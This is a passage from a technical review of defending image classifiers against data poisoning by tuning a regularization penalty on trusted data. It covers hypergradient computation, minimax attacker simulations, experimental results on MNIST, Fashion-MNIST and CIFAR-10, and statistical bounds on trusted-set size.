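Maclaurin and colleagues reduced the memory needed by running training backward to recover the earlier weights instead of storing them. They used gradient descent with momentum, where each step keeps part of the previous step's velocity. In exact arithmetic, this is reversible. On a computer, each multiplication by the momentum factor loses a little information to rounding, so they stored just the lost bits. With a momentum factor of 0.9, this needed about 200 times less memory than storing every step.

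Forward mode avoids the problem differently. It keeps a running value of zₜ = dwₜ/dλ and updates it alongside the weights:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η(H + e^λ I)zₜ − ηe^λ wₜ.

In the five-point example, z is 0 after the first step and −0.1 after the second. Multiplying −0.1 by the trusted slope of 0.4 gives −0.04, as before. Forward mode can discard old weights as it goes, and it provides a hypergradient at every step. Franceschi and colleagues used these hypergradients to update hyperparameters during training. But each hyperparameter needs its own z, which is as large as the model.

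The table below follows a comparison by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues. It lists the computing resources needed for one round of hypergradients, up to constant factors, with d weights, q quantities to differentiate with respect to, K training steps, K* steps to convergence and condition number c.

| Method | Time | Memory | Requires convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the matrix | d³ | d² | Yes |
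| Conjugate gradients | (K* + √c)d | d + q | Yes |
| Reverse mode | Kd | Kd + q | No |
| Forward mode | qKd | qd | No |

A defender with a single λ has q = 1, so forward mode is the obvious choice if a grid search is too slow. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used reverse mode because they also simulated an attacker, who can adjust every pixel of every poisoned image. With 100 images of 28 by 28 pixels, q exceeds 78,000.

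Differentiating through the training steps gives a gradient specific to one training run, with its own starting weights and order of examples. When Maclaurin and colleagues tuned learning rates, they used a new random seed for each hypergradient so that the rates would not depend on one starting point. They also found that a high learning rate can make training chaotic. Tiny changes then make the final loss jump around, and its derivative is little help in deciding which way to adjust the hyperparameters. They started with low learning rates and stopped tuning when the hypergradients began to grow, which only partly solved the problem.

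### Testing the penalty against a simulated attacker

Learning λ on one poisoned dataset shows only how well the defense works against the poison in that dataset. An attacker who expects the defender to tune λ might choose different poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed a test for this case in 2020 and used it again in 2023 with more models and penalties.

Let P be the set of poisoned points, and let F(λ, P) be the trusted loss of a model trained with setting λ on the clean data together with P. The test is to find

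min over λ of max over P of F(λ, P).

This is a minimax problem in which the defender chooses λ to minimize F and a simulated attacker, who knows the trusted set, chooses P to maximize it. In each round, the program trains the model for K steps and runs one reverse pass. It then takes a small step in λ to lower F and a small step in P to raise it, keeping both within their allowed ranges, and restarts training from the beginning.

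The 2015 PDF study used a constant penalty. Here λ changes in every round, so an attack that works only against an unpenalized model loses much of its effect during the search.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give a more general version, in which the attacker maximizes something other than the trusted loss, such as the error on a few chosen inputs. They call it a multiobjective bilevel problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Objective Bilevel Learning* that this field "remains in its infancy".

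Zhang and colleagues' method looks for Pareto-stationary solutions, which are roughly compromises where no small change improves one objective without making another worse. This suits a developer who has to balance several goals, but it is of little use in the minimax test. When the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, every combination of λ and P is already such a compromise, however badly the defender is doing.

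### Who moves first

The order of the minimum and the maximum matters. In the formula above, the defender settles on λ first, and the attacker then chooses the worst P for that λ. A real defender with a trusted set does the opposite and tunes λ after the poison has arrived. The corresponding problem is

max over P of min over λ of F(λ, P).

Grazzi and colleagues also formulate poisoning as a problem in which the attacker moves first, but their learner responds by training the model rather than tuning a penalty.

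Moving second can never hurt. Take any setting λ′ and any set of poisoned points P′. Then

min over λ of F(λ, P′) ≤ F(λ′, P′) ≤ max over P of F(λ′, P).

The left side doesn't depend on λ′ and the right side doesn't depend on P′, so the inequality still holds when P′ maximizes the left side and λ′ minimizes the right. Max-min is therefore never above min-max. The exact solution of the problem that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues wrote down would thus be a cautious estimate of the harm to a defender who tunes afterward.

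The five-point example illustrates the gap. Suppose the attacker can put the poisoned point at (1, p) for any p from −1 to 6. If the defender must choose the penalty weight before the attack, the best choice is 1.5. The two extreme attacks then give the same trusted loss of 0.145, with a fitted weight of 1.54 at p = 6 and 0.46 at p = −1. If the defender tunes the penalty weight after the attack, the attacker's best choice is p = −1, and the trusted loss is 0.08.

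The figure of 0.145 still applies to a defender who chooses a penalty once and then leaves it alone.

However, gradient steps may not find either of these exact values. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the full problem is strongly NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that always solves it, and that it is generally non-convex even when the training loss is convex. They aim for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by a small move.

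Even in the five-point example, the search can end somewhere else. Suppose it starts at p = 6 and λ = 0, and both sides take small steps. The trained weight is above 1, so the attacker wants to raise p, but p is already at its limit. The defender raises λ until the trained weight is 1 and the trusted loss is zero, which is below both 0.08 and 0.145. Both slopes are then zero, so the search stops. This point is not a saddle point, because lowering p slightly would increase the loss. It is the worst possible position for the attacker, but a slope of zero does not indicate which way to move p.

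The outcome depends entirely on the starting point. If the search starts at p = −1 instead, the trained weight is below 1, so the attacker wants to lower p but is already at the limit, and the defender lowers λ as far as the range allows. The trusted loss settles near 0.08, the correct value for a defender who tunes afterward.

Restarting from several points and keeping the most damaging result would solve this problem. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest restarts to deal with local optima when learning hyperparameters. They used ordinary gradient steps for the minimax problem and left more specialized methods, such as optimistic gradient descent and ascent, for later work.

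Once the search in such a test has produced a set of poisoned points, the defender can hold it fixed and find the best λ for it, by grid search if necessary. The trusted loss at that λ measures the damage this attack does to a well-tuned model. It is only a lower bound on the damage from the worst attack, and may be far below it. The order of moves in the min-max formula is a cautious assumption, but a weak search for the attacker's best move can more than cancel that caution, as it did when the five-point search ended at zero.

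## Tests on logistic regression and small neural networks

Most of the evidence for the learned penalty comes from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who used a few hundred training examples in 2020 and 5,000 by 2023. In both sets of experiments, tuning λ on trusted data gave low error when the training data were clean and kept most of the robustness of a heavy penalty when they were poisoned.

### One poisoned point

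The smallest test has 16 points in each of two classes and a single mislabeled point. The class centers are 6 units apart, and the classes overlap so little that an ideal classifier would misclassify about 3% of points. The attacker can put the mislabeled point anywhere in a square 19 units wide. At the far edge, the point is almost eight standard deviations from the center of the class it is labeled as.

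For each position of this point, they tried values of λ from −8 to 6 (penalty weights from about 0.0003 to 400). The best λ was high only where the point could do serious damage.

The poisoning fraction is one point in 33 at every position. A defender who knew this fraction would still not know the right penalty, which also depends on where the attacker puts the poison.

### The first tests on real images

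The first tests on real data used 512 training examples and 171 trusted ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained logistic regression to distinguish two classes in each of three image datasets: handwritten 0s and 8s in MNIST, T-shirts and pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of dogs and fish in ImageNet. They repeated each test with ten random splits of the training and trusted data.

The attacker replaced up to 85 training examples, 16.6% of the total, in batches of 17. Every poisoned point had a fixed wrong label, and the attacker adjusted its features to do the most damage.

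For the photographs, the classifier used 2,048 features that Inception-v3, a pretrained image network, computes from each picture. Putting a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network is still common, so this is the test closest to current practice. It also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because the attacker changed the features directly instead of the pixels, and there may be no photograph that produces the resulting values.

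The attacks raised the test error a lot when the penalty was very small, and also when the defender had chosen λ by five-fold cross-validation on clean data. The defender searched values of λ from −8 to 1, so the penalty weight, e^λ, was at most about 2.7. Larger values brought no improvement on clean data. A very large penalty kept the error almost flat as the poison increased, but the model was clearly worse than the others when there was no poison.

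When there was no attack, the learned penalty matched the one chosen on clean data. Under attack, its error rose much less than the other's and stopped rising toward the upper end of the poisoning range. On all three tasks, λ increased with the amount of poison and the weights moved closer to zero, as expected with an L2 penalty.

### The larger study

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published the larger study online in August 2023 and in print in November 2024. It uses ten times as many training examples, poisoning rates of up to 35%, and L1 as well as L2 penalties, and it also tests neural networks. It replaces the ImageNet task with telling airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The Fashion-MNIST task is now to tell trousers, rather than T-shirts, from pullovers, which is probably easier.

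| Task | Training examples | Trusted examples | Test examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 and 8 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers and pullovers | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and frogs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,072 |

The attacker again replaces clean examples, now in batches of 350. Each batch starts as copies of training images with their labels flipped. The program then adjusts every pixel of all 350 images at once, or 274,400 numbers for MNIST and more than a million for CIFAR-10. After finishing a batch, the program holds it fixed, resets λ and starts the next one. Five batches bring the poison to 1,750 examples, or 35%.

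Optimizing the poisoned images in batches takes less computation than optimizing all 1,750 together, but probably makes the attack weaker. The program designs the first 350 images for a training set with 7% poison and a fairly small λ, and never revises them. When the poison reaches 35%, λ is higher, so a fifth of the poison is tailored to a penalty that the defender no longer uses.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared four defenders and designed a separate attack for each, so that no defender benefited from facing an attack meant for another. The table shows their results for logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

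| Defender | Penalty weight | Error without poison | Error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | Low | Rises a lot |
| λ tuned on clean data | Chosen by five-fold cross-validation | Low | Rises a lot |
| Large fixed penalty | 1,000, or 10,000 for CIFAR-10 | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Learned penalty | Chosen on the trusted set | About as low as with no penalty | Rises moderately, and ends close to the large fixed penalty |

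The defender in the second row tunes by a standard method on 5,000 clean examples, far more than the 500 or 1,000 that the learned penalty uses. The tuning does not help because it happens before the training data is poisoned.

The penalty weights are much larger than those in the five-point example, but the program evidently divides the penalty by the number of training examples, so a weight of 1,000 comes to 0.2 per example. The study lists a learning rate of 0.1 for MNIST. If the undivided penalty were added to an average loss, a penalty weight of 1,000 would make every step of gradient descent multiply the model's weights by about −99, and training would immediately diverge. The learning rates for the other tasks also fit this reading.

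### Why a heavy penalty helps

The stability argument explains why a penalty limits the effect of any one point. Logistic regression also has a more specific weakness that a penalty reduces. Write y for the label, +1 or −1, and w·x for the model's score. The loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x)),

and the strength with which that example pulls on the weights is its feature vector x times

1 / (1 + exp(y w·x)).

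This factor is close to 0 for an example that the model classifies correctly with confidence, and close to 1 for one it gets badly wrong. Suppose the clean examples have y w·x = 5 and the poisoned ones, whose labels are wrong, have y w·x = −5. Their factors are then 0.0067 and 0.9933, so if the features are of similar size, the gradient from each poisoned example is about 148 times as large as the gradient from a clean one.

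A heavy L2 penalty keeps all the scores near zero, where the factor is ½ for every example. The solution is then approximately

w ≈ (1 / 2e^λ) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Every example's features are now scaled by the same factor. If the two classes are the same size, the weights point from the average of one class toward the average of the other. When 35% of the data is poisoned, clean examples still outnumber poisoned ones by almost two to one, and the poisoned ones can no longer gain influence by being badly misclassified.

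The same formula suggests why a heavy penalty hurts performance on clean data. Comparing class averages is a crude way to classify images because it ignores how pixels vary together and gives no extra weight to borderline examples, which show where the boundary should be. The penalty removes the influence of hard examples, whether they are false or informative.

### Why λ rises and then levels off

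Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the learned λ first rises with the poisoning fraction and then levels off, on all three tasks and with both penalties. The rise would be expected from the stability bound, because more poison exerts more total pull on the weights and a heavier penalty is needed to hold them in place. In the unpenalized model, poison made the weights larger overall, and shrinkage can repair that kind of damage.

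They interpret the leveling off as a sign that the penalty compensates for the poison only up to a point. That may well be right, but part of the leveling off comes from the scale. λ is the logarithm of the penalty weight, so it rises more and more slowly when the weight rises linearly.

In a larger version of the five-point example, the attacker moves m of 100 training points from (1, 1) to (1, 6). The fitted weight is then 1 + m/20 without a penalty, and a penalty weight of 5m brings it back to exactly 1.

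| Poisoned points out of 100 | Best penalty weight | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 3.56 |
| 14 | 70 | 4.25 |
| 21 | 105 | 4.65 |
| 28 | 140 | 4.94 |
| 35 | 175 | 5.16 |

Here the penalty always compensates fully. The penalty weight rises by 35 with each batch, but λ rises by 0.69 after the second batch and only 0.22 after the fifth, so a plot of λ would seem to level off.

A true plateau is also plausible. Once the penalty is heavy enough for the approximation above to hold, raising λ further shrinks all the weights without changing their direction. If the intercept shrinks with them, the classifier predicts the same labels with less confidence. The trusted loss depends on confidence and approaches log 2, or 0.69, as every predicted probability approaches ½. If the classifier is mostly right, raising λ further therefore increases the trusted loss, so the tuning stops there. This would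 also explain why the learned penalty and the large fixed penalty have similar error under heavy poison, since penalties beyond a certain strength give nearly the same classifier.

### L1 compared with L2

The two penalties reduced the damage by similar amounts, which is a little surprising because L1 regularization lacks the general stability guarantee. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the trusted set. They use it to choose whatever strength works on clean examples, and this can succeed without a guarantee that covers every possible attack.

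However, the fixed L1 penalties they chose for comparison were 50, 25 and 100 on the three tasks, between a hundredth and a twentieth of the L2 values. A very heavy L2 penalty still leaves small weights that point in a useful direction, but an L1 penalty above a certain threshold sets every weight to exactly zero. The model then gives all inputs the same answer, which is wrong half the time when the classes are balanced. Setting a high penalty in advance is therefore riskier for a defender with L1 than with L2.

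### Which features the model relies on

The results are less encouraging when measured by Kuncheva's index, which Xiao and colleagues had used on the PDF detectors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ranked the pixels by the size of their weights and compared the top-ranked pixels before and after poisoning. They used the top 20, 40 and 80 for MNIST, where most weights are close to zero, and up to the top 800 for CIFAR-10.

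The index fell for every defender as the amount of poison increased. It was lowest without a penalty. A large fixed penalty preserved the ranking best, and L2 did so better than L1. The learned penalty generally fell between no penalty and a large fixed one.

They explain that the learned penalty lowers error but makes the features somewhat less consistent. λ is chosen to reduce the trusted loss, which measures only how well the model predicts. A model can predict well on clean images while using different pixels from those it would have used without the attack.

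For images this may not matter much. Neighboring pixels carry nearly the same information, so a model can use one in place of another and work the same way, but the index counts the change as a complete miss. With MNIST's 784 pixels, two random sets of 20 would share about half a pixel on average, and sets that share 10 score 0.49. Keywords in a PDF file are less interchangeable, so a defender who uses the weights to find which keywords indicate malware, or to explain a decision, can't assume that a low loss on the trusted data means the list of keywords is right.

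### Small neural networks

The 2023 study also tests neural networks with two hidden layers on all three tasks. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the layers have 32 and 8 units, for a total of 25,393 weights. For CIFAR-10, they have 64 and 32 units, for a total of 198,785 weights. Each network has a single output. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues drew new random starting weights every time they updated the poisoned images, so that the attack would not depend on one favorable set.

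They compared a network with no penalty, one with a large fixed penalty, one with a single learned λ and one with a separate learned λ for each layer. They left out the defender who tunes on clean data because cross-validating so many combinations would have taken too long. The fixed L2 penalty weights were 100 for MNIST and 500 for the other two tasks.

The pattern was the same as for logistic regression. Without a penalty, the error rose a lot. With the large fixed penalty, it stayed stable but started higher. With the learned penalties, it rose only moderately. The learned penalties also gave the lowest error when there was no poison, lower even than using no penalty, because small networks trained on 5,000 images tend to overfit somewhat.

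The penalties made more difference for the networks than for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the networks' flexibility, since an attacker can bend a network's decision boundary but logistic regression's has to stay straight, and they conclude that regularization matters more in complex models. The comparison supports this conclusion for a step from no hidden layers to two, but it is weak evidence about networks with hundreds of times as many weights, which usually also have much more clean data available.

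With a lot of poison, the learned λ did slightly worse than the large fixed one. The study attributes this to the optimization, which can stop at a poor λ because the problem is not convex. If so, a defender with a single λ can easily fix this after the poison has arrived by running a grid search over a few values, including the large one, and keeping the one with the lowest loss on the trusted data. The study evaluates the λ from the joint search by attacker and defender, so a defender who took this extra step would probably do better than the reported curves show.

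### Does each layer need its own penalty?

Using a separate λ for each layer gave nearly the same error as using a single λ for all of them. As the share of poisoned training data increased, λ rose faster in the second hidden layer and the output layer than in the first layer. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first layer's λ began to catch up when around 20% of the data was poisoned, and under the heaviest attacks the effect seemed more even across the layers.

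Carnerero-Cano and colleagues see this as a sign that later layers are more vulnerable. They think the attack pushes hardest to change those layers, and the tuning counteracts this by raising the penalties on them. When discussing the results, they write only that the pattern "suggests" this, but in the conclusion they present it as something the experiments show.

There is a strong reason for doubt. The hidden units in these networks are leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small constant, so doubling a unit's input doubles its output. If we double all the weights and biases in the first layer and halve the weights that carry its output to the second, the network therefore computes exactly the same function.

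The penalties can be shifted in the same way. Suppose the three layers have weights W₁, W₂ and W₃, and the L2 penalty is

½(e^λ₁‖W₁‖² + e^λ₂‖W₂‖² + e^λ₃‖W₃‖²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in a layer. Raise λ₃ by log 4 and lower λ₁ by log 4. The penalty weight on the output layer is now four times as large, and the one on the first layer a quarter as large. Then halve W₃, double W₁, and rescale the hidden layers' biases to match. Halving the weights divides their sum of squares by four, so both penalty terms are back where they were. The network still computes the same function, so the training loss has not changed either.

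Every network under one set of penalties thus has an equivalent network with the same total penalty under the other set. If training finds the minimum and the biases are not penalized, the trusted loss depends only on the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃. A single λ can produce any value of that sum, so separate penalties have no advantage over a shared one. The same argument works for L1, with the weights scaled by the full factor instead of its square root. This is consistent with the finding that one λ and three λs gave nearly the same error.

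It also means that, under those ideal conditions, the three hypergradients would be equal, and λs that started at the same value would rise together. The differences that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observed must come from departures from those conditions. One possible cause is that training stopped after 700 or 800 steps, which may be well short of a minimum. Another is that the first layer holds about 99% of the weights. The program's rescaling of each layer's hypergradient before using it could also contribute, and it means that the speed at which a λ rises does not directly measure how much the trusted loss depends on that λ.

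The attack may still cause most of its damage in the later layers, but the penalties are poor evidence of this. A better test would reset one layer at a time to its weights from clean training, retrain the others on clean data, and measure how much of the damage remains. In networks like these, a defender needs only one λ, which a grid search can find.

### The case for a fixed penalty

The large fixed penalty is the strongest alternative to the learned penalty. It did about as well when the data were heavily poisoned, and it requires no trusted set or tuning. The main advantage of learning λ is that the model does not lose accuracy when the data are clean or nearly clean.

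That is a considerable gain for most organizations, because they do not know whether anyone is attacking them, and usually nobody is. A heavy penalty lowers their accuracy all the time, even if they never need the protection.

The size of a suitable "large" penalty also varied. For logistic regression, it was 1,000 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. For the neural networks, it was 100 on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. Finding a fixed penalty that is strong without harming the model too much requires clean data, which could instead be used to tune the penalty properly.

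The study tests fixed penalties of zero, a large value and a value that suits clean data, but not a moderate value in between. A moderate penalty might lose a little accuracy on clean data and prevent much of the harm from poison. In the five-point example, a fixed penalty weight of 1.5 gives a trusted loss of 0.04 on clean data and 0.14 under the (1, 6) attack, compared with 0 and 0.5 without a penalty. Tuning does better in both cases, but the fixed penalty still prevents most of the harm. If moderate penalties do as well on real images, the benefit of a trusted set is smaller than the four curves suggest.

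### Larger models

All of these experiments use two classes, small models and a few thousand examples at most. In the 2023 study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained on the full dataset at every step, whereas nearly everyone who trains large networks uses small random batches. The attacker knew the exact number of training steps and designed the poison for it. In the 2021 paper, they tested the attacks on models trained with batches of 64 and a lower learning rate than the attacker assumed, which is harder for the attacker. The learned penalty kept its advantage there, though only for logistic regression.

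The models are small partly because reverse mode needs a lot of memory. For the CIFAR-10 network, 800 steps take about 640 megabytes. A common image network with 11 million weights would need about 35 gigabytes, far more than either of the two 11-gigabyte graphics cards used in the tests could hold.

Larger models may have less need of this defense. In *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) observe that existing indiscriminate attacks are relatively ineffective against modern architectures. They derive a threshold for the amount of poison and find that attacks become effective only above it. If an attack barely raises the error, the trusted loss barely changes, and a tuned penalty has little to repair. The learned penalty would then be less useful for larger models than the results for two-layer networks imply, though better attacks could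 change this.

*Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024), a later doctoral thesis from the same group, includes the experiments on learned penalties and then turns to regression, where the model predicts a number. There the attacker tries to do damage and avoid detection at the same time, and existing defenses did not stop the attacks. The thesis proposes defending against them with a Bayesian model that rejects training points according to how uncertain its predictions are.

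No one seems to have independently replicated the learned-penalty results or tested a learned penalty on a larger model, though such work could appear in a paper about something else. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues released their code, so repeating the original experiments should not be hard. A useful test on a larger model would not need their attack. One could take a poisoned dataset that other researchers have already built, train an ordinary image network on it five or ten times with different values of weight decay, and choose the value that does best on a few hundred clean images. This would show whether tuning the penalty makes a noticeable difference at a realistic size, but not how well it works in the worst case, since the poison would not be designed for a defender who tunes.

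## How large the trusted set must be

A few hundred trusted examples can be plenty or far too few, depending on how many settings the defender tunes and whether the attacker has seen the examples. In the simplest case, the defender chooses from a short list of penalties using trusted examples the attacker has never seen.

### Choosing from a short list

Suppose the defender trains one model for each of K penalties and measures each model's error rate on n trusted examples. The measured rate will differ somewhat from the model's true error rate over all inputs of the same kind, because the n examples are a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²) for any one model.

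The defender needs all K measurements to be close. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the K separate probabilities, a step called the union bound. Setting that sum, 2K exp(−2nε²), equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured error rate is within ε of the true one. The table gives ε for δ = 0.05.

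| Trusted examples | ε with 20 penalties | ε with 2,000 penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | 0.140 | 0.182 |
| 500 | 0.082 | 0.106 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.075 |
| 5,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |

Trying a hundred times as many penalties widens the margin of error by only 30%, because K, the number of penalties tried, appears inside a logarithm. Halving the margin requires four times as many trusted examples.

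If every measurement is within ε of the true value, the defender can lose up to 2ε by picking the wrong model, because the chosen model may look ε better than it is and the best model ε worse. With the 171 examples that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used in 2020, this bound is 28 percentage points, which is too loose to guarantee much. Getting every measurement within one point would take about 33,000 examples.

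The bound is far too pessimistic for a defender choosing a single λ, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a true error rate of 50%, where measurements are noisiest. If the true rate is 5%, the error rate measured on 500 examples has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

The defender also only needs to rank the models correctly, not estimate their error rates accurately, and all the models are tested on the same trusted examples. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of inputs, another is wrong on 5%, and both are wrong on 4%. Only the 7% of inputs that exactly one model gets wrong affect the comparison. Among 171 trusted examples, the first model alone would be wrong on about 10, and the second alone on about 2. The defender would fail to prefer the second model less than 1% of the time.

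Models with similar penalties make nearly the same predictions, so choosing among 20 penalties is like choosing among fewer, and picking a neighbor of the best penalty is nearly as good as picking the best one. For the same reason, a gradient method that can stop at any λ is not much riskier than a fine grid. A grid of λ values from −12 to 12 in steps of 0.01 has about 2,400 entries, which gives an ε of 0.11 with 500 examples.

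The bound applies to error rates, which lie between 0 and 1, but a logistic regression's loss on the trusted set has no upper limit. If the model misclassifies one trusted example with a score of −20, that example adds 0.12 to the average loss over 171 examples. A defender with a small set may therefore do better by comparing error rates or capping the loss on each example.

Resampling can show whether a particular trusted set is large enough. The defender draws 500 examples with replacement from the 500 trusted ones, picks the best penalty again, and repeats this a few hundred times. This requires no new training because the defender already has every model's loss on every trusted example. The set is too small if the selected penalties vary and their losses are far apart, but if their losses are similar, the choice between them hardly matters.

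### Tuning many hyperparameters

The logarithm no longer keeps ε small when there are many hyperparameters. If the defender tries ten values for each of h penalties in every combination, K is 10ʰ, and ln(2K/δ) grows in proportion to h. With 500 trusted examples, ε is 0.08 for one penalty and 0.10 for three. For 2,000 penalties, ε is more than 2. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. The defender would also have four adjustable numbers for each trusted example, enough to fit the peculiarities of those examples.

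This kind of overfitting does happen in practice. In *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) produced it in two experiments that tuned hyperparameters by gradient descent on a validation set, the data used to choose settings. In the first, they used 200 validation images to learn a separate weight for each of 2,000 handwritten digits, half of them mislabeled, as in data hyper-cleaning. In the second, they used 100 validation images to tune the roughly 200,000 numbers in a network's first layer as hyperparameters. When they trained for many steps and updated the hyperparameters many times, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose.

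Random search did not overfit in either experiment, but it reached a higher validation loss than gradient descent. Trying 10,000 random settings of the 200,000 hyperparameters barely lowered the validation loss. When Bao and colleagues reduced the number of hyperparameters, random search and gradient descent fitted the validation data about equally well, but gradient descent had the higher test loss. This is another reason to use a grid for one or a few penalties.

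Their theory compares the two methods by the expected gap between true and measured loss. If the loss is between 0 and 1, the expected gap for the best of K candidates is at most √(ln K/(2n)), where n is the number of validation examples. This is about 0.055 for 20 penalties and 500 examples. It is smaller than the 0.082 in the table because it limits an average, whereas the table's margin has to hold 95% of the time. For gradient tuning with s updates, the limit is roughly proportional to sᵏ/n, where k is between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks faster than the first as the validation set grows, but rises much faster with more search.

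The gap can also grow with the number of training steps between updates. In the worst case, Bao and colleagues' upper bound on the gap grows exponentially with this number. If the training loss is convex, the bound grows with the square of the number, and if the loss is strongly convex, it does not grow. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is the safest case because its loss is strongly convex as long as the penalty weight stays above some positive minimum. A two-layer network's loss is not strongly convex, so the bound can grow with the number of steps.

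The theorem assumes that the step size for the hyperparameters shrinks during the search, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge differs from practice. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used a constant step size when they learned λ, so the theorem does not strictly cover their search.

Later experiments found overfitting with larger validation sets too. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) used 1,000 validation images to learn weights for 2,000 training images, and the test loss still rose with eight training steps per update. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, mislabeled half the training digits at random and varied the size of the validation set. With 500 validation images, validation and test error were higher than with larger sets.

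### The sensitivity study

In the experiments by Bao and by Zhang, where no attacker had designed the training data to do harm, more validation data helped or could be expected to help. The result is less clear when an attacker designs the poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023) fixed the sizes of the training and test sets and, for logistic regression only, varied the trusted set around its usual size of 500 examples for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

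| Task | Larger trusted set, no penalty | Larger trusted set, learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Higher test error | Higher test error |
| Fashion-MNIST | Similar test error | Higher test error |
| CIFAR-10 | Higher test error | Lower test error |

The right-hand column applies to both L1 and L2 penalties. On two of the three tasks, then, a defender with a learned penalty did better with fewer trusted examples.

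The study also reports the relative decrease in test error, defined as

(error with no penalty − error with learned penalty) / error with no penalty.

If the error is 20% without a penalty and 8% with a learned one, the relative decrease is 0.6. Regularization helped in all the experiments, and it helped most against strong attacks.

The relative decrease in test error is awkward for comparing trusted sets of different sizes, because the error without a penalty changes as well. Suppose a larger trusted set raises that error from 20% to 25% while the error with a learned penalty stays at 10%. The relative decrease rises from 0.5 to 0.6, although the defender is no better off. The test error with the learned penalty is a better guide to how much trusted data to collect.

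Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute the results to what their simulated attacker knows. The attacker sees the trusted set and designs poison to raise the loss on it. If the set is small, the attack overfits, doing a lot of damage on those examples but less on the test set. With a larger trusted set, the attacker knows more about the inputs the model will receive, so the attack does more damage on the test set.

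The attacker can overfit far more than the defender. On MNIST, the attacker adjusts 274,400 pixel values at once to raise the loss on 500 images, while the defender adjusts only λ. The attack is like tuning hundreds of thousands of hyperparameters on a small validation set.

This explanation fits MNIST well. It also fits CIFAR-10 if we account for a second effect, which is that more trusted examples lead to a better choice of λ. Without a penalty, the larger trusted set made the CIFAR-10 attack stronger, but with a learned penalty the error fell, so the better choice of λ apparently outweighed the stronger attack. This is plausible because a heavy penalty reduces accuracy on clean data most on CIFAR-10, so a poor choice of λ does more harm there.

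The Fashion-MNIST results are harder to explain. The size of the trusted set made little difference to the attack on the unpenalized model, but smaller sets gave lower error when the penalty was learned. Perhaps the attack overfits a small trusted set and so looks more harmful than it is. The defender would then learn a larger λ than the true damage justifies, and the extra regularization might happen to reduce the test error. Comparing the learned λ across set sizes would test this.

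These results don't justify discarding trusted data, because the smaller sets helped only against an attacker who had seen them and used nothing else to judge the damage. A real attacker could collect more examples of the same kind and design the poison on those to avoid overfitting to the small trusted set. Although the simulated attacker knows the defender's system perfectly, it is not the worst possible attacker for test error.

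### Why the bound fails when the attacker sees the set

The selection bound assumes that the K models do not depend on the trusted examples. Each measured error rate is then an average over independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. When the training data is clean, this assumption holds because the defender keeps the trusted set out of training.

An attacker who reads the trusted set breaks the assumption without changing the set. The poison then depends on the trusted examples, and the trained weights depend on the poison. All K models therefore depend on the examples used to test them, so even K = 1 is no longer safe.

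One could try to repair the bound by counting every poisoned set the attacker might have chosen. With 274,400 pixels and 256 possible values for each, the logarithm of that count is about 1.5 million. With 500 trusted examples, ε is then 39. A bound that covers every linear classifier at once avoids this count because it holds however the attacker influences training. But it requires several times as many trusted examples as the model has weights, and the trusted set had only 500 examples for the 785 weights of logistic regression on MNIST.

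The attacker in the 2023 study tries to raise the loss on the trusted set, so the measured error tends to be higher than the true error. Overestimating the damage is a fairly harmless mistake for the defender.

A different attacker could cause the opposite mistake by adding correctly labeled copies of the 500 trusted examples to the training set, along with many mislabeled images. A flexible model with a weak penalty could memorize the copies, so the trusted loss would be lower with weak penalties, just as if the defender had trained on the trusted set. The copies would make up 10% of a training set of 5,000. Before tuning, the defender should search the training data for trusted examples and near-copies of them.

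### Keeping the set secret

The bound holds again for any poison if the attacker has no information about which examples are in the trusted set, even if the attacker knows the model, the training data, the list of penalties and the kind of data the defender trusts. Once the training set is final, the K models are fixed, and the trusted examples are a fresh random sample on which to compare them. More trusted data then reduces the risk of choosing a bad model without helping the attacker.

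Even if the trusted set is kept secret, an attacker can gather similar data and design the poison against that, as Xiao and colleagues did successfully with separate sets of PDF files. Secrecy would still let the defender measure the damage accurately, but the defender might find that no penalty repairs it.

Reusing a secret trusted set also weakens the guarantee, although slowly. The trusted examples affect the released model only through λ, so an attacker who sees the model can learn nothing about them beyond which of the K penalties was chosen. Suppose a defender retunes every month for a year, with 20 penalties and the same 500 examples. If the attacker does not react to earlier results, the bound has to cover 240 models, and ε rises from 0.082 to 0.096.

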